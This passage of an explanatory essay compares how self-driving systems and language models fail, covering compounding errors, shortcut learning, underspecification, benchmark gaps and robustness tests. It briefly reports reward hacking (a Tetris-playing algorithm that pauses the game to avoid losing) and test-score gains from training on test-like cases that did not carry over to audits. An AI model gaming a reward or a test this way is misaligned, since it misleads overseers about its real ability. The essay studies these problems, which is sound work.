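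Collecting more rare examples should help with sparse data, but it may not remove a shortcut. If a car has learned to recognise roadworks by their traffic cones, ten thousand more recordings of roadworks with cones won't teach it to recognise roadworks without them. Sparse data and shortcuts can also occur together, since a rule such as "always steer around obstacles" is easiest to learn when exceptions are rare.

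### Errors that feed back into later inputs

A small steering error can carry a self-driving car into an unfamiliar position, where it makes a larger error. Language models can go wrong in the same way, because each new token depends on the text they have already written.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state a limit on how bad this can get. Let ε be the probability that a model departs from the expert's action in situations the expert would meet, and let T be the number of steps. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the total expected cost, then:

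J(model) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The square appears because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps, and after it the model may get all the remaining steps wrong. Suppose ε is 0.0001 and T is 100. If the model always recovered immediately, it would make 0.01 mistakes per run on average. If it never recovered, it would make about 0.5, or 50 times as many, and doubling T would roughly quadruple that 0.5.

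Training the model to correct its own mistakes can improve this worst case. In DAgger, the model drives, an expert labels the right action in each situation it reaches, and the developer adds these examples to the training data and repeats the process. If the expert could recover from any single mistake with at most u of added loss, the model's extra loss is at most uTε, with ε now measured in the situations the model itself reaches. For a fixed u, this bound grows in proportion to T.

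Long tasks can fail even without such feedback. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing T steps without a mistake is pᵀ. At 99% reliability per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that small improvements in p can therefore greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. The longest task it can complete with probability s is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For s = 50%, that is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%.

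Sinha and colleagues then tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave language models a list of words with a number for each, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake. They also edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate models were at turn 100. Increasing model size did not fix this.

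Language models' tendency to make more errors after earlier ones resembles the copycat problem in driving. In both cases, recent outputs predict the correct next output well in the training data, but poorly when the model has just made a mistake. The language experiment gives strong evidence that earlier errors cause later ones, because the researchers directly changed the error rate in the model's history. It is less clear that language and driving models learned to rely on recent outputs for the same reason.

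Reasoning models did not show this effect. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) presents a run of 196 dependent tool-call steps as evidence against pessimism about long tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a much longer task and stresses that how finely a system applies error correction is critical. For an even chance of finishing a million steps without a mistake, a system can make only about one uncorrected error per 1.4 million steps on average.

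The assumption that all steps are equally risky is also doubtful. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors in text concentrate on a small share of key tokens. If a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens, each with a 1% error rate, and the rest are essentially always right, the whole answer is right 82% of the time. If every token had a 1% error rate, the whole answer would be right only 0.004% of the time.

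Language models can also revise earlier statements as they write, but their ability to correct themselves is limited without an outside check. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides self-correction into noticing an error, finding it and fixing it. It proposes that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder for them to correct.

### Why feedback may be worse for cars

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, treat driving and text generation as examples of the same imitation problem. They show that the error bound need not grow with T², where T is the number of steps, if the expert is deterministic, the model uses the same parameters at every step, and some setting of those parameters reproduces the expert exactly. The model must also be trained with the logarithmic loss, which is standard for text. The bound then grows in proportion to T,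 or stays constant if the total possible reward is fixed.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) argues that such results don't carry over well to physical control. A language model can choose exactly the same token as an expert, but a driving system's steering angle will nearly always differ slightly from the expert's. The paper constructs systems in which a smooth, deterministic imitator's error grows exponentially with the number of steps, T, even though disturbances to the system die away by themselves. With discrete actions such as tokens, the error grows at most polynomially, for example as T². The same mechanism could therefore be much more severe for a car than for a language model.

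The exponential result describes the worst case. Foster and colleagues also trained models to control a simulated walking robot, which has continuous actions, and found that performance did not worsen on longer runs. Simchowitz and colleagues found that more varied demonstrations can prevent the problem and that predicting several actions at once helps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies the same two remedies.

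### Does the argument explain too much?

The training methods that produce these failures also produce successes, including proofs of open problems in mathematics. The shortcut theory can fit any result if it attributes every success to the intended rule being easy to learn and every failure to a shortcut being easier. Geirhos and colleagues argue that networks do generalise, but often in ways people didn't intend, as when image classifiers confidently label some abstract patterns as guitars.

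"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" also describes shortcuts in animals and people. Rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze were smelling the paint. If rats take shortcuts too, the mechanism may be common to learning in general, and it is less surprising that cars and chatbots fail in similar ways. But a theory that general is little help in predicting which shortcut a particular system will learn.

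Gerigk and colleagues' results show why this is hard to predict. They trained several robot models on the same demonstrations of two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. After the swap, π0 attempted the task associated with the viewpoint in 99% of cases, while SmolVLA never did. Replacing only the vision-language model inside SmolVLA changed its behaviour, and a replacement with better general benchmark scores made it more prone to shortcuts.

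The researchers could partly predict these differences without running the robot. They compared a model's internal activations in a swapped case with its activations for the instructed task and for the task that matched the cue. This measure ranked 21 combinations of model and viewpoint in nearly the same order as their shortcut rates (Kendall's tau of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). But someone has to suspect a particular cue before using the measure.

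SmolVLA's success rate also fell from 62% with the original pairings to 10% in the swapped cases with the largest difference in viewpoint, even though it never followed the cue. Most of its failures on unfamiliar inputs therefore need another explanation, perhaps that the new combination of view and movement was itself difficult.

Reinforcement learning changes the argument because it rewards a model for results instead of for matching recorded behaviour. It also lets the model practise in situations that its own mistakes create, which should reduce compounding errors. But the model can also find shortcuts to the reward. Geirhos and colleagues mention an algorithm that avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game.

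### What happens when researchers change the training

If a shortcut causes a failure, removing the shortcut should reduce the failure. Gerigk and colleagues tested this with a method called task scrubbing, which leaves the demonstrations unchanged. During training, an extra classifier learns to identify the task from the robot's visual features, while the training process adjusts those features to make the classifier fail. The images become a less reliable guide to the task, so the robot relies more on the instruction.

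In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small text model to answer questions about lists of up to eight coloured shapes. It learned to match items by their position, a shortcut that failed on longer lists. Further training with pictures of the shapes made the model match items by their content, and it kept doing so when given text again.

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) passed an image classifier's features through part of a pretrained language model. The paper tested this method on data with deliberate shortcuts, such as training photographs in which most women were blonde and most men were not.

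| Change to training | Unfamiliar test | Accuracy or success before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task scrubbing, π0 | Simulated robot, swapped viewpoints | 0% | 48% |
| Task scrubbing, a SmolVLA variant | Real robot, swapped cup colours and backgrounds | 0% | 100% |
| Pictures of the shapes | Longer text lists | 37.2% | 69.5% |
| Filler tokens that the model ignores | Longer text lists | 37.2% | 57.5% |
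| Pictures and filler tokens | Longer text lists | 37.2% | 83.6% |
| Part of a language model | Women who are not blonde | 27.7% | 53.8% |
| Part of a language model | Waterbirds on land | 12.5% | 20.2% |

Task scrubbing gives the most direct evidence that shortcuts cause failures. It lowered π0's shortcut rate from 99% to zero, while success with the original pairings barely changed. A simple classifier could still identify the task from the visual features afterwards, so π0 had kept the information but stopped relying on it. The method was less reliable with a related model, π0.5, which kept a shortcut rate of about 90% in one of three training runs. The researchers also used results on unfamiliar cases to choose the scrubbing strength, which a developer who doesn't know the shortcut couldn't do.

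The filler tokens in Buzeta and colleagues' experiment spread the text over more positions without adding information. They produced nearly two thirds as much improvement as the pictures. Much of the gain therefore did not require a second modality, but the pictures caused a larger change in how the model matched items. The same researchers found a similar, smaller shift in Qwen models, where versions with vision also did better on long text lists than their text-only counterparts.

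The language guidance helped much less with the birds, and the classifier still got about 80% of waterbirds on land wrong. Geirhos and colleagues argue that adding more data rarely removes shortcuts, although changing the data to block a particular shortcut can work. For the robot with the brown and white backgrounds, a few demonstrations with the colours swapped would probably help more than thousands of ordinary ones.

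Adding language to a driving model can also change its answers without making it use the scene better. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) trained small VLMs on accident videos and had some of them explain what would have prevented the accident before choosing whether to stop, slow down or keep going. This made those models more cautious in general. On videos of ordinary driving, one Qwen model chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time with this training and 25% without it.

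When Oh and Lee then hid the object that caused the accident in each video, the Qwen model changed its decision in 52% of cases. It changed its decision in 55% of cases when they hid an irrelevant object. People changed their decisions much more often when the cause was hidden. In these tests, the model's extra caution persisted after reinforcement learning that rewarded good decisions.

### Road failures with other causes

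Cummings's article also contains evidence against a single cause for road failures, because several of its explanations don't involve a learned shortcut. She blames human coding errors for several crashes, including those of a driverless Pony.ai car that hit a sign and a TuSimple lorry that hit a concrete barrier. About 20 Cruise cars caused a traffic jam when they lost their connection to the company's operations centre. A Waymo car once blocked a street in San Francisco because somebody hadn't fully closed a back door.

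Hand-written rules can also make a perception error worse. In Uber's Tempe crash, either a more accurate detector or better rules for tracking and braking might have prevented the collision.

Other failures may come from missing information. An up-to-date map of ramp closures might have kept Waymo's cars out of the Phoenix roadworks, whatever their models had learned about signs. In Austin, a person gave the wrong answer about the school bus. Language models have similar problems when an image fails to upload or a length limit cuts off an answer.

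To identify the cause of a road failure, engineers would need to replay it with one part of the system changed. They could replace the detected objects with their true positions, restore an earlier software release or update the map. If the car still made the mistake with correct positions and a correct map, the fault would probably lie in prediction or planning, though a hand-written rule could still be the cause. Companies have the logs and software to run such tests, but public recall reports rarely include enough detail for outsiders to run them. Nobody outside the companies can therefore say what share of road failures comes from the way the models learn.

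## Whether the failures reflect a common gap in testing

Language models and self-driving systems may also fail in similar ways because developers test them in similar ways. This explanation doesn't require the two kinds of model to learn alike. It has four premises:

1. Developers choose models by their scores on tests that come from the same sources as the training data.
2. Such tests can't distinguish between models that behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.
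3. Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is therefore left largely to chance.
4. The failures that surprise people are the ones that the tests left out.

The first premise is true of a lot of published research. CARLA benchmarks before Fail2Drive mostly reused scenarios from the models' training, and GSM8K's test questions come from the same collection as its training questions. Companies such as Waymo presumably test much more widely, but outsiders can't see those tests.

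The fourth premise is nearly true by definition. If a test reveals a failure before release, the developer either fixes it or at least expects it. Surprising failures would therefore be ones that the tests missed, whatever their cause. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise.

### Models with equal scores that behave differently

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on new data similar to the training data but behave differently on other kinds of data.

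Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person initially infects β others a day and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 1.3 with D = 1 and β = 0.35 with D = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.3 a day, so they fit the early data equally well. But the first epidemic peaks with about 3% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 58%.

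The same thing happens in neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models differed only in the random starting point of the last training stage. Two that they compared closely were almost identically calibrated on photographs from four familiar types of camera, but their calibration differed markedly on a fifth type, which neither had trained on. A developer with photographs from only the first four types would have had no reason to prefer either model.

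*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) found a much larger difference among language models. The paper tested 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of their final layer and the order of the training examples. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor".

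This is strong evidence for the second premise, but it also shows the limits of better testing. Guessing would give 50% on the swapped sentences, so even the best of the 100 copies was unreliable, and a perfect test could not have found a good model among them.

D'Amour and colleagues' results for photographs show the same limit. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger model first trained on 300 million other images. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

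| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Brightened | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual positions and settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Accuracy varied about 24 times as much between copies of ResNet-50 on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. But average accuracy fell by 56 points, and the best of 50 copies would probably score only about 25%. Underspecification explains why some copies did a little better than others, but not the large drop they all shared. Some of that drop may be due to the detail that pixelation removes.

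Some of the variation between copies is also noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. For the smaller model, test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated figure for an unlimited test set was 0.21, so most of the difference between runs came from which questions happened to be in the test set. For the larger model, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the difference was in the models themselves. Noise of this size can't account for McCoy and colleagues' range of 66 points.

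There is less evidence about driving. The best example is probably the comparison by de Haan and colleagues, in which the model that better predicted held-out human driving had more collisions when it drove, so a developer relying on that standard test would have chosen the worse model.

### When familiar scores predict unfamiliar ones

The most serious challenge to the second premise comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to large networks, and compared each model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. In many cases the results fell almost exactly on a line:

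Φ⁻¹(unfamiliar accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. With a = 0.7 and b = 0, a model that scores 84.1% on familiar data scores 75.8% on unfamiliar data, and one that scores 97.7% scores 91.9%. Both models lose accuracy, but their ranking stays the same. If this relationship held everywhere, ordinary tests would be a good way to choose a model for unfamiliar conditions.

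The fit was close for some kinds of shift. Across 219 models, accuracy on familiar images explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs. For satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4%. More training data, longer training and different settings moved models only along the line.

But Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. Models that detected tumours in tissue images with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new hospital. When the researchers added plain random noise to small photographs, accuracy on the original photographs explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy on the noisy ones, compared with 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs. Their theory assumes that the shift doesn't depend on the models being tested, so the linear relationship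 between familiar and unfamiliar accuracy can fail when somebody chooses a shift to exploit those models.

Accuracy on the line and underspecification can be reconciled because Miller and colleagues compared weak models with strong ones, while D'Amour and colleagues compared copies of a model that scored nearly the same on familiar inputs. A test on familiar inputs can separate a good model from a bad one and still be useless for choosing between two models with similar scores.

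In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the line often results from averaging. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset and recorded which unfamiliar examples each model got right. They searched for a group of these examples on which models that scored better on familiar examples did worse, and checked the result on models not used in the search.

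The correlation between models' accuracy on familiar chest X-rays and on those from a new hospital system was 0.86 across all 71,433 new images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. This can happen if the models' accuracy differs widely on the remaining images. Suppose model A gets 70% of the 55,000 right and 95% of the rest, while model B gets 72% and 80%. Model A is then more accurate overall, at 75.8% to 73.8%, even though it is less accurate on the subset, which contains about three quarters of the images.

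A search for examples that break the pattern will tend to find some. However, random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most difficult images had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. The subsets found by the search also had some recognisable content. In photographs from wildlife cameras, they included partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, while the excluded photographs showed bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. The size of the effect varied a lot. In a dataset of sketches, the largest subset that broke the pattern contained only 250 of 3,929 images.

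*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives the conditions under which a test reveals reliance on shortcuts. Under those conditions, it shows, there is no "accuracy on the line", meaning a strong correlation between models' accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Most of the leading test sets audited in the paper still show this correlation, and the paper presents this as a sign that they don't test reliance on shortcuts. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the correlation could also appear because the models tested had few harmful shortcuts.

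### Unfamiliar tests with familiar shortcuts

Adding unfamiliar data to a test doesn't necessarily fix the test. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer a question by picking out a phrase from a passage. The models were trained on SQuAD, a popular collection of such questions, and some relied on shortcuts such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question.

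To measure this, the researchers divided SQuAD's held-out questions into those a shortcut could solve and those it couldn't. For example, a model with 90% accuracy on the first group and 72% on the second would have a relative drop of 20%. They ranked the models by their average drop across five shortcuts, then compared that ranking with the one from each of six tests. They also trained a new model on each dataset to see how much it relied on the same shortcuts.

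| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (Kendall's tau) | Average drop for a model trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD's own held-out questions | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Two of the five unfamiliar tests, NaturalQuestions and NewsQA, were much worse than SQuAD's own questions at indicating how much a model relied on shortcuts. A developer who chose the top model on either test could end up with one that relied on shortcuts 23% more than the best available model.

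The last column shows that models learn the same shortcuts from other datasets as from SQuAD, in some cases much more strongly. A model can therefore do well on "unfamiliar" questions by using a shortcut that still works there. Shared shortcuts don't fully explain which datasets make bad tests, because models learn the shortcuts strongly from TriviaQA, and it was still the best test for them. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the unusual formatting of SearchQA and NaturalQuestions also affects the scores. They compared only a small selection of models, so the exact correlations are uncertain.

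Even if a test contains the right cases, its average score can hide a weakness, just as an overall crash rate can hide bad driving in rare situations.

In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) looked for this problem in 19 language-model benchmarks, using 36 models. They grouped questions by how similarly a model responded to them, measured how evenly the model's performance was spread across the groups, and then removed questions from overrepresented groups. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, stayed fairly stable, but scores on PubMedQA, which covers medical research, often changed significantly. The right balance of topics depends on what people will use the model for, so neither the original score nor the adjusted one is simply the true score.

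### A test that exaggerated the failure

Flawed tests can also make models look worse than they are. ImageNet-V2 followed the original ImageNet procedure as closely as possible, but models still scored about 12 percentage points lower on the new photographs. This looked like evidence that models fail after even a very small shift.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to the way the new set was matched to the old one. The matching used selection frequency, the share of people who agree that a photograph shows the object named in its label. This measure is noisy when only a few people see each photograph. Suppose six people in ten would agree with the label of a typical candidate photograph. If one photograph scores nine out of ten, that score is probably partly luck, and a second group of people would probably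 give it a lower one. If the old photographs came from a clearer collection, a score of nine out of ten there would involve less luck. The two sets would then have the same scores, although the new photographs were harder to recognise.

After Engstrom and colleagues measured the selection frequencies again and corrected for this bias, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. So roughly two thirds of the apparent failure came from how the test was built. Some of the clauses meant to be irrelevant in GSM-Symbolic may have exaggerated a failure in a similar way, because they weren't really irrelevant.

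ImageNet-V2 is also one of the tests that fit Miller and colleagues' line most closely. A test can therefore rank models very well and still give a misleading idea of how badly they fail.

### Two findings from 2026

A language model's score on a test can rise without a matching improvement elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) experimented on older versions of Anthropic's Claude. Training a model on cases like those in a test of fictional ethical dilemmas improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a rather different task, cut its misbehaviour on the same test to about zero.

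The first result fits both explanations, because the training produced a narrow improvement and the test failed to reveal that it was narrow. The audits exposed the problem, which is a good argument for keeping some tests separate from anything that guides training.

The second finding concerns ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its staff's own jobs. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that rank highest on its index of benchmark scores.

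The testing explanation would predict a gap between benchmark scores and performance at work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an earlier account of the project, reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. It suggests that the gap arises because benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, because developers sometimes train models to do well on benchmarks, and because work also requires a model to gather context and use tools.

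Close overall scores on an index can also hide differences that more specific benchmarks would reveal. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares the same two models. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167.

Results also depend on which kinds of work a test covers. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but calls it bad at software engineering. It is unclear how familiar any of these tasks were to the models. A model can fail at a long task even if every part of it is familiar, so the gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work is only indirect evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

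### Can a gap in testing cause a failure?

One objection is that a gap in testing can leave a failure undetected but doesn't cause it. A driving model that mistakes a mailbox for a traffic cone does so whether or not anyone has tested it with mailboxes.

This is true of a single finished model, but developers usually train several candidates and keep the one with the best score. If a shortcut raises the test score, they may release a model that relies on it. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) gives a plausible example. It fine-tuned two vision-language models on images with misleading cues. As the training covered more kinds of cue, the models improved on kinds they hadn't seen, but their accuracy on ordinary images fell. A developer who looked only at accuracy on ordinary images would reject the more robust versions.

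Hand-written software can also fail because of a gap in testing, without any learned shortcut. Uber's engineers had not designed their system to account for pedestrians outside crossings, and a test with a few jaywalkers might have revealed this.

The benefit of better testing depends on whether any of the candidate models is good. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers trained text classifiers on data from two sources, such as clinical notes from two hospitals. About 80% of the texts from one source had a given label, compared with 20% from the other, so a classifier that only recognised the source would be right 80% of the time. The researchers then reversed these proportions, so the same classifier would be right only 20% of the time.

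They measured accuracy in the worst-performing combination of source and label. With ordinary training, it averaged 57% across three datasets after the reversal. They also tested versions of the model saved partway through training, but none came close to the accuracy on familiar data, even when they chose the best version using the reversed test itself. Discarding some of the training examples to remove the link raised the average to 65%.

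The failure persisted even though the researchers knew about it and had an ideal test for it, whereas changing the training data helped. This favours the learning explanation, at least for this kind of shortcut. But versions saved during one training run are a narrow set of candidates, and choosing between different designs might have achieved more. The eight-point improvement also left many errors unexplained.

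By 2020, researchers had been testing for these failures for years, and testing alone had not given them a reliable remedy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine training methods, including some designed for unfamiliar data, on seven collections of images. Carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as any of them. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* suggests instead that ordinary training looked good because the tests contained no harmful shortcuts. However, Tan and colleagues' reversed test did contain such a shortcut, and most of the specialised methods still gave only small, inconsistent gains.

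A failure can also persist because the test for it is too small. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared methods for correcting shortcuts, using datasets in which most of the rare groups had only two examples. The scores used to choose settings were too optimistic and sometimes pointed to the wrong settings. A model that guesses between two answers has a 25% chance of getting both examples in such a group right, so if a developer tries 20 settings, at least one will almost certainly get both right by luck.

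Waymo's cars also kept passing stopped school buses after a software fix. This doesn't favour either explanation, because Waymo's tests of the new software may have had gaps too.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The cleanest experiment would vary the training data and the test independently. Researchers could add a misleading cue to the training data, as Tan and colleagues did, then train many copies of a model with the cue and many without it. From each group, they would choose one copy using an ordinary test and another using a test that includes cases where the cue gives the wrong answer. They would then measure the chosen copies' failures on a separate set of unfamiliar cases, used for neither training nor selection.

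| Training data | Test used to choose | Prediction if learning is the main cause | Prediction if testing is the main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the cue | Ordinary | Frequent failures in nearly every copy | Failure rates that vary widely between copies |
| Contains the cue | Includes misleading cases | Still frequent failures | Few failures |
| Cue removed | Ordinary | Few failures | Failure rates that still vary widely |
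| Cue removed | Includes misleading cases | Few failures | Few failures |

The second and third rows matter most because the two explanations predict different results there. The variation between copies also matters, since a better test can help only if some copies fail and others don't. If they all fail in the same way, the test has no better copy to select. Both explanations could also be partly right, in which case changing the data and the test together would help more than changing either alone.

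The experiment could support a common explanation only if it included both a driving model and a language model. The cue could be a cone that appears at every blocked lane for the driving model and a phrase that appears in every trick question for the language model. If better selection fixed the language model but not the driving model, their errors would need separate explanations even though they looked alike.

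Researchers could also vary the strength of the cue. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) did this with a harmless habit of Tülu 3, a language model that tended to write "I hope it is correct" when answering two-part mathematics questions. When the fine-tuning data never contained the phrase, the model never used it, which rules out earlier training as the source. Adding more examples with the phrase, or more of the same examples without it, changed how often the model used it. If learning causes a failure, the failure rate should change with the training data in the same way, even if the developer never changes the test. If a gap in testing explained the failure, there would be no particular reason to expect this pattern.

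A third experiment would use a driving system that doesn't learn. Fail2Drive's hand-written planner did well on unfamiliar routes, but its designers had extended it to handle them. Engineers could write a planner using only the standard CARLA scenarios, then run it on the new ones without changing it. If it also drove into walls and blocked roads, that would show that narrow development and testing can cause those failures without any learning. If it stopped, the learning explanation would look stronger. However, the planner might stop just because it has a simple rule to brake for anything in its path, which has little to do with how well it was tested.

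Companies could run a more realistic version with their own releases. Waymo, for example, could replay the closed lanes with several candidate versions of its software from before the freeway recall. If some candidates stayed out, a better test could have prevented the incidents. If every candidate drove in, Waymo would have needed different training data, a different design or a hand-written rule.

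## Methods for testing robustness before and after release

Robustness tests differ mainly in where their unfamiliar inputs come from. A developer can alter familiar inputs, collect new ones, search for inputs that cause errors, or release the system and observe how it performs. The choice matters because passing a test is evidence only of how the system handles inputs like those in the test.

### Synthetic corruptions and rewordings

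The easiest way to make unfamiliar inputs is to alter familiar ones without changing the right answers. Testers add fog or blur to recorded road images, and they reword questions or add typing errors. The original labels still apply, so testers don't have to write new ones.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, did this with eight standard language-model tests. They wanted to separate two reasons why a model's answers vary. Some questions are hard for the model however they are worded, while others it gets right in one wording and wrong in another. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its variance splits into two parts:

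Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

V_item is the variance between questions' average scores, with each question's score averaged over all its wordings. V_prompt is the variance of scores between wordings of the same question, averaged over all questions.

Two models with the same accuracy score can fail in different ways. Suppose each gets 50% on a test with ten wordings of every question. The first gets half the questions right in all ten wordings and the other half wrong in all ten, so V_item is 0.25 and V_prompt is 0. The second gets every question right in five wordings and wrong in five, so V_item is 0 and V_prompt is 0.25.

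Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These shares are upper limits because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, and a model that answers somewhat randomly would also give different answers to the same wording. Wording can also account for a large share of the variance even when the problem is small, because a model that is right 98% of the time has little variance overall.

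The table shows how many percentage points some of the models lost on six multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Typing errors and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

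Each figure is the drop from the worst change in its group, so a typical typing error causes a smaller drop than the one in the first column. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have tidied the questions into language that is easy for other models to process, so the small losses from paraphrases are weak evidence of how models handle the way people write.

A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, so someone choosing between models with similar scores should probably test them with several wordings first. When Claude wrote out its reasoning steps, its accuracy rose, but the average drop from word-level changes only shrank from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

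Measuring how much disruption a model can tolerate requires testing it at several levels of disruption. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) tested four fairly small or older models on the 100 arithmetic problems behind GSM-Symbolic, altering the problems in six ways, each at five increasing levels. The study recorded the first level at which a model's accuracy fell below 80% of its own starting score. GPT-4o-mini fell below that threshold with irrelevant or padded context that Gemini 2.5 Flash handled well, while all four models fell below it when the prompt contained conflicting instructions. A seventh change made the problems unanswerable, and models received credit for declining to answer. They usually declined when essential information was missing, but tended to calculate an answer when the premise was impossible.

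*The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 robot perception competition that attracted 143 teams and used corrupted inputs to test driving models. In one track, VLMs answered questions about damaged images of road scenes, including questions about the damage itself. The baseline model scored 43.5 out of 100 and the winning team 61.0. In the final phase, the winner answered every question about the damage correctly but only 53% of the multiple-choice perception questions, compared with the baseline's 79%. This suggests that recognising damage to an image is a different skill from working out what the image shows.

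Another track moved the lidar to new positions on the car, as a manufacturer might on a new model. The baseline detector scored 0.605 in mean average precision, a standard measure of how well a system finds and locates objects, and the best entry scored 0.784.

Neither leaderboard compares each system with its own score under normal conditions, so the gains may reflect generally better models as well as more robust ones. The winning team in the language track had also trained its system on deliberately damaged images. That is a sensible way to prepare a car for fog, but it makes those kinds of damage familiar, so the score is a poor guide to how the system would handle other kinds.

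Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, damaged the text that driving models receive as well as their sensor data, for example by deleting words or inserting a passenger's conversation. They also corrected a flaw in the usual scoring. Ordinary averages leave out any case in which a model fails to produce a usable path, so a model can improve its average by failing completely on the hardest cases. Their score is:

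(average error with damage / average error without damage) × (1 + share of unusable outputs)

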